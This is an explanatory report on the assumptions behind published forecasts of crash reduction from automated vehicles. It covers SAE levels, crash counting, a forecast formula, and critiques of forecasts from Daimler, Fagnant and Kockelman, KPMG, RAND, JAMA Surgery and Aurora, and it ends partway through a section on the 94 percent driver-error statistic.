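# Forecasts of crash reduction from highly and fully automated vehicles: their assumptions and how to test them

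## What a crash-reduction forecast is made of

Automated vehicles are cars, vans, trucks and shuttles that steer, brake and watch the road themselves. For more than a decade, carmakers, government agencies and university researchers have published forecasts of how many crashes these vehicles will prevent, ranging from about a third of all crashes to nearly every one. A lot of this range comes from assumptions other than how good the technology will get. Forecasters also have to estimate how many crashes would happen without automated vehicles, how much of the driving the vehicles will do, which crashes they could influence at all, what new crashes they will cause, and whether people will travel more once nobody has to drive.

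Hardly anyone could measure these quantities when the best-known forecasts appeared, so the forecasters assumed values for them. In *Safety Benefits of Automated Vehicles*, Winkle (2016) reviewed the accident research of the time and concluded that forecasts for highly and fully automated vehicles rested on numerous assumptions that researchers still had to refine and validate.

### Levels of automation and operating areas

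Most people in the field use the scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers. It defines six levels according to which parts of driving the machine takes over. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, even in a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, because a momentary intervention does not count as driving. A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed. A Level 2 system controls both while the driver watches the road and supervises. From Level 3 upward, the hardware and software perform the whole driving task while engaged, and engineers call them an automated driving system. At Level 3 a human must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system does not rely on a human to take over, so if something breaks it has to bring the vehicle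 to a safe state by itself. A Level 5 system does the same with no limits on place or conditions, except those that would also stop a human driver.

Highly automated vehicles drive unsupervised within set limits (in practice, mainly SAE Level 4), and fully automated vehicles drive wherever a human could (Level 5). Older German work can use these terms differently. Winkle used the scale of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, on which "highly automated" corresponds to SAE Level 3 and "fully automated" to Level 4. That scale has no equivalent of Level 5.

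The set limits make up the operating area, which SAE International calls the operational design domain. It consists of the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the makers designed the system. SAE gives as examples a system that works only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, and a vehicle that never leaves a military base, runs only by daylight and stays at or under 25 miles per hour. The vehicle on the base would do little to reduce deaths on rural highways. Because Level 4 vehicles differ so much in their potential to prevent crashes, a forecast for "Level 4 vehicles" means little unless it names the operating area.

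The levels also describe the feature in use at a given moment, not the car. A car with a Level 4 freeway feature needs a human driver again once it leaves the freeway. So the sensible measure of adoption is the share of all miles that automated systems drive, which can be far lower than the share of cars that have such systems.

### Counting crashes

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. In the United States, both numbers come from the federal government. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 6,180,241 police-reported crashes and 3,294 billion vehicle miles for that year, or about 1.9 crashes per million miles. Deaths are much rarer, so their rate is usually given per 100 million miles. In 2024, 1.19 people died and 74 were injured per 100 million miles.

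Police-reported crash counts omit the many crashes that never enter police records. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, estimates that there were about 13.1 million crashes in 2024, including unreported ones, more than twice the police count. It also estimates 4.9 million injuries serious enough for someone to consult a doctor, compared with 2.42 million injured people in NHTSA's figures. Anyone comparing the crashes of a company that logs every scrape with those of human drivers, who often report nothing, has to account for this gap first.

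Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or the vehicles involved in them. The 6.18 million police-reported crashes of 2024 involved about 10.9 million vehicles, since most crashes involve two. That works out to 1.9 crashes per million miles, but about 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. A fleet operator that divides its own cars' crashes by their miles gets the second kind of rate. Comparing it with the national 1.9 would make human drivers look some 40 percent safer than they are.

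A forecast also depends on how severe a crash must be to count. Of the crashes police recorded in 2024, 36,297 (0.6 percent) killed someone, and 1.68 million injured someone without killing anyone. The other 72 percent damaged only property. A forecast for all crashes is therefore mostly about property damage, and the same technology may be much more or much less effective at preventing deaths. For this reason, researchers pick a severity threshold. Police use broad categories such as killed, incapacitating injury and non-incapacitating injury. Crash investigators often prefer the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which Winkle describes as running from 1 for light injuries to 6 for extremely critical or fatal ones, and they classify a person by the worst single injury.

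The choice of threshold can greatly change the starting number. NHTSA's *Overview of the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) covers only police-reported crashes in which a passenger vehicle needed towing or someone outside a motor vehicle was killed or suffered an injury in one of those police categories. This restriction alone lowers the national estimate from 6.18 million crashes to 2.88 million.

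### Experience and assumption

The central distinction in Winkle's review is between what he calls a posteriori numbers, which come from past crashes, and a priori numbers, which come from reasoning about crashes that have not happened.

Winkle's main example of an estimate from experience is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Mercedes-Benz made it standard, and the number of its cars involved in skidding accidents caused by driver error fell from about 2.8 per 1,000 registered in Germany in 1998/1999 to 2.21 in 2000/2001, roughly a fifth. This estimate is based on actual crashes, but it is open to dispute because other things changed over those years too. Winkle warns that overlapping safety measures make it hard to prove the effect of any single one.

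In 2010, Winkle and a psychologist examined 100 reconstructed accidents to judge whether the driver aids then on sale, such as lane departure warning and adaptive cruise control, would have prevented them. They counted an accident as preventable only when every development expert for the system in question agreed. They found that 127 drivers and passengers would have been injured instead of 175, a reduction of 27 percent. Even this careful estimate holds only if every car carries the systems, the systems never fail within their limits, and every driver reacts to the warnings in the best possible way. Winkle points out that the sample was too small to be statistically reliable. A more serious problem is that no sample of old accidents, however large, could show whether drivers react well to the warnings, because the drivers in those accidents never received any.

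Engineers now tend to speak of prospective and retrospective assessment for much the same split. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, describe the order in which the two are done in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Developers start with projections because nothing else is available. After launch, the vehicles must accumulate enough miles for statistics before anyone can do a retrospective study, which compares real crashes with and without the system. Scanlon and colleagues treat on-road performance as the gold standard.

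In 2016 there was no retrospective evidence on highly or fully automated cars, because no manufacturer had put one into series production. Every number about them was a forecast, including the carmaker Daimler's forecast that cars would cause almost no accidents by 2070. According to Winkle, the forecasters lacked manufacturers' specifications, information on the systems' functional limits, and reliable data on when the systems would reach the market and how fast they would spread.

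### Target crashes and effectiveness

A car that drives itself only on freeways cannot prevent a collision at a village crossroads. The crashes a system could influence are its target crashes, which Winkle calls its "area of action". They set an upper limit on how many crashes the system can prevent, and Winkle warns that people frequently mistake them for the benefit. The share of target crashes that the system does prevent is its effectiveness, or "degree of efficiency" in Winkle's terms. Winkle expects this to be well below 100 percent as a rule.

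Both quantities are hard to determine in practice, as a German research project from 2009 shows. Winkle and experts from several carmakers examined 13,821 injury accidents from GIDAS, a database that investigators build by going to accident scenes around Hannover and Dresden. They asked which of these accidents 13 planned warning functions for connected cars might influence. The target share ranged from 0.2 to 24.9 percent of accidents, depending on the function. The 13 shares cannot be added together because a single accident may be a target for several functions.

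The researchers then estimated the effectiveness of cross-traffic assist, which warns of vehicles approaching from the side. They tried three driver reaction times (0.54, 0.72 and 1.06 seconds) and assumed that drivers who reacted successfully braked at full pressure and the others at half. The estimated share of target accidents avoided ranged from 9.9 to 73.3 percent. The warning and the accidents were the same in every case, so this sevenfold difference came from the assumptions about the driver. A forecast for an automated driving system replaces the driver's reaction with the system's own perception, planning and braking, for which the forecasters of 2016 had no figures.

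The American method for finding target crashes is more mechanical. Yanagisawa, Najm and Rau, in *Preliminary Estimates of Target Crash Populations for Concept Automated Vehicle Functions*, first list what each automated function does and under what conditions. They then translate this into the terms of crash records: location, the movements just before the crash, driving conditions, travel speed and the state of the driver. Finally, they search the national databases for crashes that fit. Two of their concepts show how much the target crashes depend on where a vehicle operates. An urban shuttle keeps to designated city streets and may be limited to about 25 miles per hour, while a "universal" shuttle travels on every kind of road at up to about 80. A high-speed crash on a rural highway is therefore a target crash for the universal shuttle but not for the urban one, although neither needs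 a driver.

Yanagisawa and colleagues leave it to others to multiply the target crashes by an effectiveness figure from research studies and field tests. They also decline to use 93 percent as the target share for automated vehicles in general, as many presentations and articles had done. That figure comes from a disputed finding that human error was the critical reason for 93 percent of crashes. Yanagisawa and colleagues object that it does not account for what a given function does. It also includes crashes that simpler aids, such as forward collision warning, would have prevented without automated driving.

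### The forecast as a formula

Let B be the number of crashes in a year with no automated vehicles on the road. Suppose automated vehicles take over a share p of the miles people would otherwise have driven. If those miles are of average risk, people would have had B × p crashes on them.

When an automated system replaces human drivers, it prevents a share e of the target crashes, which make up a share a of all human crashes. This leaves 1 − a × e of the human crash rate. The system also has some crashes that happen only because the vehicle is automated, for instance when a sensor fault makes it brake when nothing is in the way and the car behind runs into it. If the rate of these crashes is a share n of the human rate, the automated vehicle crashes at 1 − a × e + n times the human rate.

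One more thing can change, and that is how much people travel. If automated vehicles drive 1 + v miles for every human mile they replace, their crashes grow by the same factor. Subtracting what happens with automation from what would have happened without it gives

crashes averted = B × p × [1 − (1 + v) × (1 − a × e + n)]

This example uses invented round numbers: a million crashes a year, 20 percent of miles automated, a target share of 90 percent (the crashes automation could prevent), 80 percent of those prevented, added crashes at 2 percent of the human rate, and no extra travel. The automated vehicles crash at 1 − 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.30 times the human rate. They have 60,000 crashes on miles where human drivers would have had 200,000, so they avert 140,000. The table holds B, p, e and n constant and changes only the target share and then the travel.

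| Case | a | v | Crash rate relative to human drivers | Crashes averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide reach | 0.9 | 0 | 0.300 | 140,000 |
| Narrow reach | 0.34 | 0 | 0.748 | 50,400 |
| Narrow reach, 20 percent more travel | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.748 | 20,480 |

The vehicle prevents target crashes equally well in all three rows, but the forecast falls by 85 percent from the top row to the bottom. A forecaster could defend any of the three forecasts with a plausible-sounding assumption.

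Some of the quantities matter more in combination than alone. Twenty percent more travel offsets only 12,000 of the wide-reach vehicle's 140,000 averted crashes, because each extra mile is fairly safe, but it offsets nearly 30,000 of the narrow-reach vehicle's 50,400. If travel grew by about a third, the narrow-reach vehicle would produce no net reduction in crashes, while travel in the wide-reach vehicle could more than triple before its reduction disappeared. The importance of induced travel thus depends on how safe the vehicles turn out to be, but different researchers usually study travel and safety.

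Winkle warns against counting every target crash as prevented, which is the same as setting e to 1. In the wide-reach case, this error raises the forecast from 140,000 to 176,000. The adoption share also limits how many crashes can be prevented. Flawless vehicles that drive a fifth of the miles, with no extra travel, can prevent at most a fifth of the crashes.

The formula's largest omission comes from its use of average risk. It holds only if the miles that automation takes over are as dangerous as the rest, and there is little reason to expect that. NHTSA attributes 30 percent of the traffic deaths of 2024 to crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver, so a robotaxi that mostly carries people home from bars replaces very different miles from one that carries sober commuters. Risk also varies by place. Scanlon and colleagues report a study of one driverless fleet in San Francisco, whose early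 test areas had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, the cars shifted to denser districts, and the human crash rate where they drove was over 30 percent above the county's. In the wide-reach example, with nothing else changed, the vehicles would avert 182,000 crashes if the replaced miles were 30 percent riskier than average and 98,000 if they were 30 percent safer.

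B is also less certain than it looks. For a forecast about 2040, it means the crashes that would happen that year without automated driving, which nobody has observed. The US traffic death rate fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 to 1.19 in 2024, and NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) put it at 1.10 for 2025. Stability control, emergency braking and better roads will keep preventing crashes in human-driven cars, and a forecaster who holds B at today's level wrongly attributes that reduction to automation.

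Two-car collisions are a smaller problem for the formula, which assigns each crash to one vehicle's miles. If a fifth of the traffic is automated and cars collide at random, 36 percent of two-car collisions would involve at least one automated car, so a system that avoids other drivers' mistakes could prevent more crashes than p suggests. The formula also leaves out the benefit when a crash still happens but at a lower speed and with less serious injuries, unless the forecaster applies it separately to each level of severity.

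### The evidence before driverless fleets

Two scoping reviews from the start of the 2020s show how researchers had been choosing values for these quantities. Scoping reviews map the research on a question without grading the quality of each study.

For *Safety Implications of Higher Levels of Automated Vehicles* (2022), Tafidis, Farah and colleagues searched the literature in August 2020 for studies of how Level 4 and 5 vehicles would change road safety. They screened more than 4,000 records and kept 24 studies, of which fifteen used traffic simulation, eight analysed crash records and one was a prediction model. Twenty studies reported benefits and eight reported harms; some reported both. The reviewers concluded that automated vehicles could improve safety, but that the evidence came mainly from assumptions about what the vehicles could do and how they would behave, not from real data.

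The crash-record studies follow almost the same steps as the formula: they identify what the vehicles can do, match those abilities to crash types, count the crashes of those types, and apply an effectiveness or an adoption share. Most set effectiveness at 100 percent, within stated boundary conditions. Nearly all assume that every vehicle is automated, and several leave out new kinds of crash or hold the human crash rate constant. Setting e to 1, n to 0 and p to 1 in the wide-reach example raises the number of crashes averted from 140,000 to 900,000.

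Tafidis and colleagues note that the studies of this type reported only benefits. When n and v are both zero, the bracket in the formula reduces to a × e, which cannot be negative. A study that sets them to zero cannot show harm, so the absence of harm in its results is not evidence of safety.

All eight unfavourable results came from the simulation studies, often at intersections or when few of the vehicles were automated. These studies were weak because traffic simulators do not produce crashes, so researchers counted simulated near-misses. The counts depended heavily on the following distances and other driving habits that the researchers had programmed in. The only prediction model, by Kalra and Groves, did allow for changes in travel demand and human safety and for the automated vehicles' improvement over time, but it was built to try out the method, not to assess the vehicles.

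Sohrabi, Khodadadi and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the automated vehicle safety performance*, sorted the literature by method and found six approaches. Each can supply some part of the forecast:

- Target crash population studies estimate a, the share of crashes within reach.
- Safety effectiveness estimation supplies e.
- System failure risk assessment bears on n, since it deals with what happens when components break.
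- Traffic simulation looks at how automated and human-driven vehicles get on together in a stream of traffic.
- Driving simulators put real people into staged situations with an automated vehicle.
- Road test data analysis works from what test vehicles did on public roads, and so comes closest to experience.

Sohrabi and colleagues compared the six methods on whether their input data existed, which levels of automation they suited, and how reliable their estimates were. Besides flaws in the methods, they raised concerns about uncertainty over how companies would deploy the vehicles, the possibility that passengers and other road users would take more risks around them, and safety problems that had yet to emerge. If other road users take more risks, the crash rate can change even on miles that no automated vehicle drives, and the formula has no term for that change.

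Both reviews describe the field before driverless cars had driven many miles. Waymo has since reported 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) through June 2026 in the Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta areas. That is less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year, but it is a different kind of evidence from anything the reviewers had. A fleet's crash record gives the combined quantity 1 − a × e + n directly for the streets where the fleet drives, so nobody has to guess a, e and n separately.

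## The published forecasts and what each assumes

Four of the six main forecasts were made before driverless fleets had a crash record. The other two came later, but the forecasters still had to guess what share of driving would be done by automated vehicles.

### Forecasts from before the fleets

Daimler's accident researchers produced one of the first comprehensive forecasts. According to Winkle, they predicted that automation would cut crashes by 10 percent by 2020, 19 percent by 2030, 23 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 71 percent by 2060, and eliminate almost all of them by 2070. Daimler had a stake in the subject, and its board member for research and development, Thomas Weber, spoke in an interview of the company's "path to accident-free driving".

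The forecast started from the 198,175 injury crashes in Germany in 2010 in which cars were the main cause. Of these, 58,725 happened when vehicles turned at or crossed intersections, 44,812 in parallel traffic, and 30,737 when the driver lost control. The researchers used expert estimates, other forecasts and the GIDAS accident database to set their assumptions about how quickly automation would reach the market and how each type of crash would change as it did. They expected intersections to be the hardest part, with their share of all crashes rising by around 10 percent between 2010 and 2060, while the share from loss of control and parallel traffic fell by around 15 percent.

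Daimler measured the crashes but guessed nearly everything else, including the timing. The forecast reduction grows by 4 percentage points between 2030 and 2040 and by 27 in the next decade. Accident data could not supply that jump, so it has to come from the experts' opinion of when automated cars would become common or when they would work well. Winkle's account does not separate the two.

The forecast also covers only crashes caused mainly by cars, which made up 68.7 percent of German injury crashes in 2010. The 50 percent reduction forecast for 2050 is therefore about 34 percent of all injury crashes. Winkle expects an automated car to avoid some collisions that somebody else would have caused, so leaving those out makes the forecast too low. But the researchers also ignored technical failures and physical limits, such as a child who runs into the road too late for any car to stop. They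 therefore set the formula's added crashes to zero, which makes the forecast too high. Nobody has shown that the two errors are of similar size.

The forecast also uses a fixed base for sixty years, although crash numbers can change without automation. Injury crashes caused mainly by cars fell 26 percent in nine years, from 266,885 in 2001 to 198,175 in 2010, before cars could drive themselves. Daimler's researchers expected automation to take thirty years to achieve a slightly smaller reduction. Anyone can now compare the forecast's first figure, a 10 percent reduction for 2020, with German accident records.

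The best-known American estimate is that automated vehicles would save 21,700 lives a year in the United States once they made up 90 percent of the market. It comes from *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), a policy paper that Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman of the University of Texas at Austin wrote for the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank in Washington. Their 2015 journal version, with the same main title, kept the figure.

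They looked at three levels of adoption. For each one they chose a crash rate relative to human drivers and an amount of extra travel per vehicle, which is nearly all that the formula needs. With their figure of 5.5 million crashes a year for B, the formula comes close to their published results:

| Adoption | Crash rate below human drivers' by | Extra miles per vehicle | Crashes averted, from the formula | Crashes averted, as published | Lives saved, as published |
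|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 20 percent | 220,000 | 211,000 | 1,100 |
| 50 percent | 75 percent | 15 percent | 1,959,000 | 1,880,000 | 9,600 |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 10 percent | 4,406,000 | 4,220,000 | 21,700 |

The formula overshoots the published crash counts by about 4 percent and the lives saved by more. Starting from Fagnant and Kockelman's figure of 32,367 deaths a year, it would give about 25,900 lives saved at 90 percent adoption. The formula probably overshoots because Fagnant and Kockelman assumed smaller benefits for people outside cars, who make up a much larger share of deaths than of crashes. They assumed that pedestrians and cyclists would get half the benefit, since only one of the two parties in such a crash has the technology. They assumed about a quarter for motorcyclists, partly because around half of fatal motorcycle crashes involve no other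 vehicle. These fractions are also guesses, but they are more careful than Daimler's choice to leave out other people's crashes.

Fagnant and Kockelman based the 50 percent reduction on the finding that alcohol, drugs, distraction or fatigue play a part in over 40 percent of fatal crashes. Automated vehicles would not have these failings, and they added a further reduction for fewer traffic violations, such as running red lights. They based the 90 percent reduction on the belief that driver error is the main reason for over 90 percent of crashes. In both cases they set the effectiveness to 1 for crashes in which a human failing played a part. They stated one condition, that malfunctions of the automated system would be minimal.

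The scenarios with higher adoption also assume safer vehicles. As adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent, the number of automated vehicles grows ninefold, while the number of lives saved grows almost twentyfold. If the vehicles at 90 percent adoption were still only 50 percent safer than human drivers, the same calculation would give about 11,000 lives saved a year. Nearly half of the lives saved at 90 percent adoption therefore depend on the vehicles becoming safer as they spread.

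They accounted for added travel better than most forecasters of the time. Their simulations of shared automated taxis showed the cars driving empty for part of the day, and they expected the earliest buyers to have the most unmet demand for travel. Their main estimate left out the extra driving that freer roads would attract if automation eased congestion. In 2013 they calculated that this could raise total travel by 26 percent at 90 percent adoption, and in the journal version they put it at 37 percent. Even with the higher figure added to the travel already in the estimate, crashes would fall by about 73 percent instead of 80 percent. In their example, if travel doubled while the crash rate per mile fell by 90 percent, total crashes would still fall by 80 percent.

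They also held the crash rate of human drivers at its 2011 value, as Daimler had done with its 2010 count, and gave no year for any of the adoption levels. They thought that automated cars might reach the mass market by 2022 or 2025, but they listed the lack of a study projecting when each level of adoption would occur as one of the most pressing gaps in the research. The estimate of 21,700 lives saved applies to a hypothetical United States where 90 percent of vehicles drive themselves, and people who quote it with a date have added the date themselves.

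In *Marketplace of Change*, a 2015 white paper for car insurers, the consulting firm KPMG forecast that crashes per vehicle would fall by about 80 percent by 2040. It expected the average crash to become more expensive, because cars full of sensors cost more to repair. The 80 percent figure combines adoption, effectiveness and everything else in the formula, so a reader who doubts one of these can't change it and see how the forecast changes.

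KPMG forecasts crashes per vehicle, the figure insurers need because they sell policies on vehicles. The national total depends on how many vehicles there are and how far each one drives. If shared cars halved the number of vehicles while each drove twice as far, an 80 percent fall in crashes per vehicle would mean a 90 percent fall in crashes overall. If households instead bought extra cars and sent them on errands empty, the same fall per vehicle would mean a national reduction of less than 80 percent.

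KPMG's 80 percent figure for 2040 is easy to confuse with an older one. In a 2012 report cited by Fagnant and Kockelman, KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research noted that connected vehicles could mitigate up to 80 percent of crashes with unimpaired drivers. Connected vehicles exchange warnings with each other and with roadside equipment, and a human may still be driving them. The older figure is an upper limit on the crashes this one technology could influence, known as its target crashes, and it has no date or adoption share. The 2040 figure is meant to be an outcome.

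### RAND's 500 futures

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, asked in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) whether automated vehicles should go on sale when they are only slightly safer than the average human driver, or whether regulators should hold them back until they are nearly perfect. They compared releasing the vehicles once they were 10 percent safer with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

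Whether releasing automated vehicles early saves more lives than waiting depends on how fast people adopt them, how fast they improve, how much people travel and how much safer human driving becomes in the meantime. Kalra and Groves did not claim to know any of these, so they ran a model through 500 combinations of values and counted the road deaths under each policy. In nearly all of the combinations, early release saved more lives than waiting, in some cases hundreds of thousands more, and the gap grew over longer periods.

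An example with invented numbers shows why releasing automated vehicles early can save more lives than waiting for safer ones. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads without automated vehicles. Once sales begin, automated vehicles take over another 2 percent of all miles each year. They start out 10 percent safer than human drivers and improve to 90 percent safer over 20 years, whether or not they are on sale. Over 40 years, releasing them immediately saves about 548,000 lives, and waiting 20 years saves about 151,000.

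Nearly all of this difference arises because early release gives the vehicles a head start in adoption. By the time they are 90 percent safer, they already drive 40 percent of the miles under early release and none under the policy of waiting. The mediocre early cars save only about 3,000 lives in the first five years.

The result reverses if crashes by the early cars make people so angry that governments take the cars off the road after five years, and sales start again from nothing in year 26. By the same arithmetic, early release then saves only about 89,000 lives over the 40 years, and waiting is the better policy. More data on how the vehicles drive would not settle whether the public would react like that, because the reaction depends on politics and trust.

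Kalra and Groves explored 500 hypothetical futures without predicting which would occur or assigning them probabilities. Early release does better in nearly all of them, so that conclusion holds under a wide range of assumptions. Early release is still not nearly certain to be better, because other researchers could have chosen a different 500. The hundreds of thousands of lives are the difference between two policies in some of the futures, not RAND's forecast of how many lives automated vehicles will save.

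The model also takes the safety of the vehicles as given. Releasing a vehicle once it is 10 percent safer makes sense only after someone has established that it is, and in 2017 nobody had driven enough miles to do so.

### Forecasts since the fleets arrived

By 2025, forecasters could base the safety figure on experience with automated vehicles. *JAMA Surgery* published the research letter *Forecasting the Impact of Fully Automated Vehicle Adoption on US Road Traffic Injuries* that December. Armaan Malhotra, a neurosurgery resident at the University of Toronto, and Avery Nathens, a trauma surgeon at Toronto's Sunnybrook Health Sciences Centre, led the work. The Canadian government and brain-research charities funded it.

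The paper is presented as a simulation study, but it does not simulate any crashes. It uses NHTSA's figures for injuries and miles travelled from 2009 to 2023 to forecast how many people would be injured over the following decade with no change in automation. It then assumes that automated vehicles would take over some share of the miles and cut the risk of injury on those miles by some percentage, and calculates how many injuries this would prevent.

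In the least optimistic scenario in Byford's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries*, automated vehicles drive 1 percent of all miles and are 50 percent safer than human drivers, which prevents more than 67,000 injuries. In the most optimistic scenario, they drive 10 percent of all miles by 2035 and are 80 percent safer, and more than a million people avoid injury.

Malhotra told Howe in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?* that the team took the 80 percent figure from Waymo's public comparison of its own cars with human drivers, and tested 50 percent as a more conservative value. He said most of the data came from big cities, so applying it to rural areas and long stretches of highway means extrapolating.

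The adoption share was still a guess, and it affects the forecast more than the safety figure does. The optimistic scenario assumes ten times the adoption of the pessimistic one and 1.6 times the safety benefit, which together explain the roughly fifteenfold difference in injuries avoided. Malhotra told Howe that he was surprised by how sensitive the numbers were to adoption, and that reaching a million would take a "monumental effort".

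At the 2024 rate, crashes would injure about 24 million people in the United States over ten years. If automated vehicles drove 10 percent of the miles for the whole decade and were 80 percent safer, they would prevent about 1.9 million of those injuries. The published best-case figure is just over half of that, and the pessimistic figure is just over half of what a constant 1 percent share would give. Both fit a share that climbs gradually and reaches its full value only at the end of the decade. In the best case, automated vehicles would therefore prevent only about 4 percent of the decade's injuries.

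Malhotra and Nathens forecast another decade of road injuries from 15 yearly totals, which do not follow a smooth trend. The baseline forecast therefore had a broad confidence interval, and even the most optimistic scenario stayed inside it. NHTSA also replaced the survey behind its injury estimates in 2016 and cautions against comparing years across the change, which makes any trend through this period harder to trust.

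In the final year of the best case, automated vehicles drive 10 percent of the miles and prevent 80 percent of the injuries on them, which would lower injuries that year by 8 percent. By NHTSA's early estimate, the death rate per mile fell by nearly 8 percent between 2024 and 2025, when automated vehicles drove a tiny fraction of the miles. Deaths and injuries don't always change together, but ordinary year-to-year changes are large enough to hide an effect of this size.

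If the assumptions about adoption and safety are right, automated vehicles would still prevent a million injuries. But because of the overlap, nobody could tell from national injury totals in 2035 alone whether automation had caused a decline. To find that out, researchers would have to compare automated vehicles with human drivers on similar roads.

The newest of these forecasts is about freight trucks. Aurora, which develops a self-driving system for these trucks and stands to gain from the forecast, commissioned the economic analysis from the consultancy Steer Group. In its March 2026 press release, *Autonomous Trucking to Put $9 Billion Back in U.S. Consumers’ Pockets Annually*, Aurora reports that self-driving trucks could prevent up to 490 deaths, 8,800 injuries and 23,000 crashes in 2035, and values this at $9.4 billion a year.

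According to FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds*, the "up to" safety figures come from an accelerated deployment scenario in which 170,000 self-driving trucks cover 33 billion miles a year by 2035. The rollout would begin in Texas, Arizona, Florida and Georgia and aim for a national network by 2030. Cannon (2026), in *Going driverless would drop trucking insurance 40%, give $9 billion back*, reports the same 490 deaths as a plain projection, without "up to" or the scenario, but adds that the forecast of where the trucks will run depends partly on California changing its laws to permit them.

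In press coverage, Cannon puts the trucks at 8 percent of the fleet and FreightWaves puts them at roughly 15 percent of the market. Both can be right, because 33 billion miles spread over 170,000 trucks is about 194,000 miles per truck each year. Federal rules limit a human to 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour break, but a driverless truck can keep going. The share of miles is the relevant figure for safety.

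Aurora's release gives no figure for how much safer the trucks would be, but it can be estimated. Crashes involving large trucks kill about 5,300 people a year. Trucks drive over 200 billion miles a year, so 33 billion miles would be 15 to 16.5 percent of the total. If those miles were of average risk, human-driven trucks would have killed about 800 to 870 people on them. To prevent 490 of these deaths, the automated trucks would have to be 56 to 62 percent safer.

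The 62 percent reduction needed to prevent 490 deaths is smaller than the one Waymo reports for its cars, so the estimate does not look wildly optimistic on this point. But it assumes that the replaced miles carry average risk, which probably makes it look more plausible than it is. Long-haul trucks spend much of their time on interstates, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, and if the replaced miles are safer than average, the trucks would have to be more than 62 percent safer to prevent that many deaths. FreightWaves cites Waymo's record as support, along with the federal finding that driver error accounts for 87 percent of the truck crashes in which the truck was at fault. Waymo's record comes from passenger cars on city streets, and the 87 percent figure does not account for how many of those crashes automation would prevent.

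Self-driving could also lower the cost of running a truck by 15 to 25 percent per mile, Cannon reports, and lower prices usually bring more freight onto the road. If self-driving trucks are 60 percent safer but drive a fifth more miles than the trucks they replace, they would save about 425 lives instead of 490. This modest loss would come from the same cost reductions that Aurora counts as a benefit to consumers.

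### The assumptions side by side

In the table, "measured" means the forecasters took a value from records, "borrowed" means they took it from someone else's study of automated vehicles, and "guessed" means they or their experts chose it.

| Forecast | Result | Crashes without automation | Adoption | Safety of the vehicles | Extra travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler, as reported by Winkle | Almost no injury crashes caused by cars in Germany by 2070 | Measured: 198,175 in 2010 | Guessed, with help from experts and other forecasts | Guessed for each crash type, with no technical failures | None mentioned |
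| Fagnant and Kockelman, 2013 and 2015 | 21,700 lives a year in the US at 90 percent adoption | Measured: 2011 crash rates, held constant | Set at 10, 50 and 90 percent, with no dates | Guessed: 50, 75 and 90 percent safer | Guessed: 20, 15 and 10 percent more miles per vehicle |
| KPMG, 2015 | Crashes per vehicle down about 80 percent by 2040 | Past crash frequency per vehicle | Guessed | Guessed | Not separated out |
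| RAND, 2017 | Early release saves more lives than waiting in nearly all of 500 futures | Varied | Varied | Set at 10, 75 or 90 percent safer on release | Varied |
| JAMA Surgery study, as reported by Byford | 67,000 to over 1 million US injuries avoided in a decade | Measured for 2009–2023, then projected with a broad interval | Guessed: 1 to 10 percent of miles | Borrowed from Waymo (80 percent), with 50 percent as a cautious guess | None mentioned |
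| Aurora, 2026 | Up to 490 lives a year in US trucking in 2035 | About 5,300 deaths a year in large-truck crashes | Guessed: 33 billion miles in an accelerated scenario | Works out at 56 to 62 percent safer on miles of average risk | None mentioned |

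## Human error and the share of crashes automation could prevent

Fagnant and Kockelman inferred the share of crashes that automation would prevent from the share that involve driver error, and companies, officials and researchers have made the same argument many times since. In the formula, this argument supplies a value for a, the share of crashes that automation could influence. The usual figure, 94 percent, comes from one American survey. Other researchers have used the same survey to argue for about a third.

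### The survey behind the 94 percent

From July 2005 to the end of 2007, NHTSA investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. For each crash, they recorded how the vehicle was moving beforehand, the event that led to the first impact (such as a car leaving its lane), the immediate reason for that event, and other factors that probably made a crash more likely. Statisticians weighted the sample to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide. Most people who quote the 94 percent figure take it from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a two-page summary by the statistician Santokh Singh.

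NHTSA calls the immediate reason the "critical reason" and says it is often the last failure in the chain of events leading to a crash. Investigators normally chose one critical reason per crash. They assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes (±2.2 points), to the vehicle in 2 percent, and to the road or weather in 2 percent. In the other 2 percent, the reason was unknown. The summary warns readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

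Singh reports driver errors as shares of the crashes assigned to drivers, so converting these figures to shares of all crashes means scaling them down slightly.

| Critical reason | Examples | Share of driver-assigned crashes | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | Inattention, distraction, failing to look properly | 41 percent | 39 percent |
| Decision error | Driving too fast for conditions, illegal manoeuvres, misjudging a gap | 33 percent | 31 percent |
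| Performance error | Overcorrecting, poor steering | 11 percent | 10 percent |
| Non-performance error | Mostly falling asleep | 7 percent | 7 percent |
| Other driver error | | 8 percent | 7 percent |

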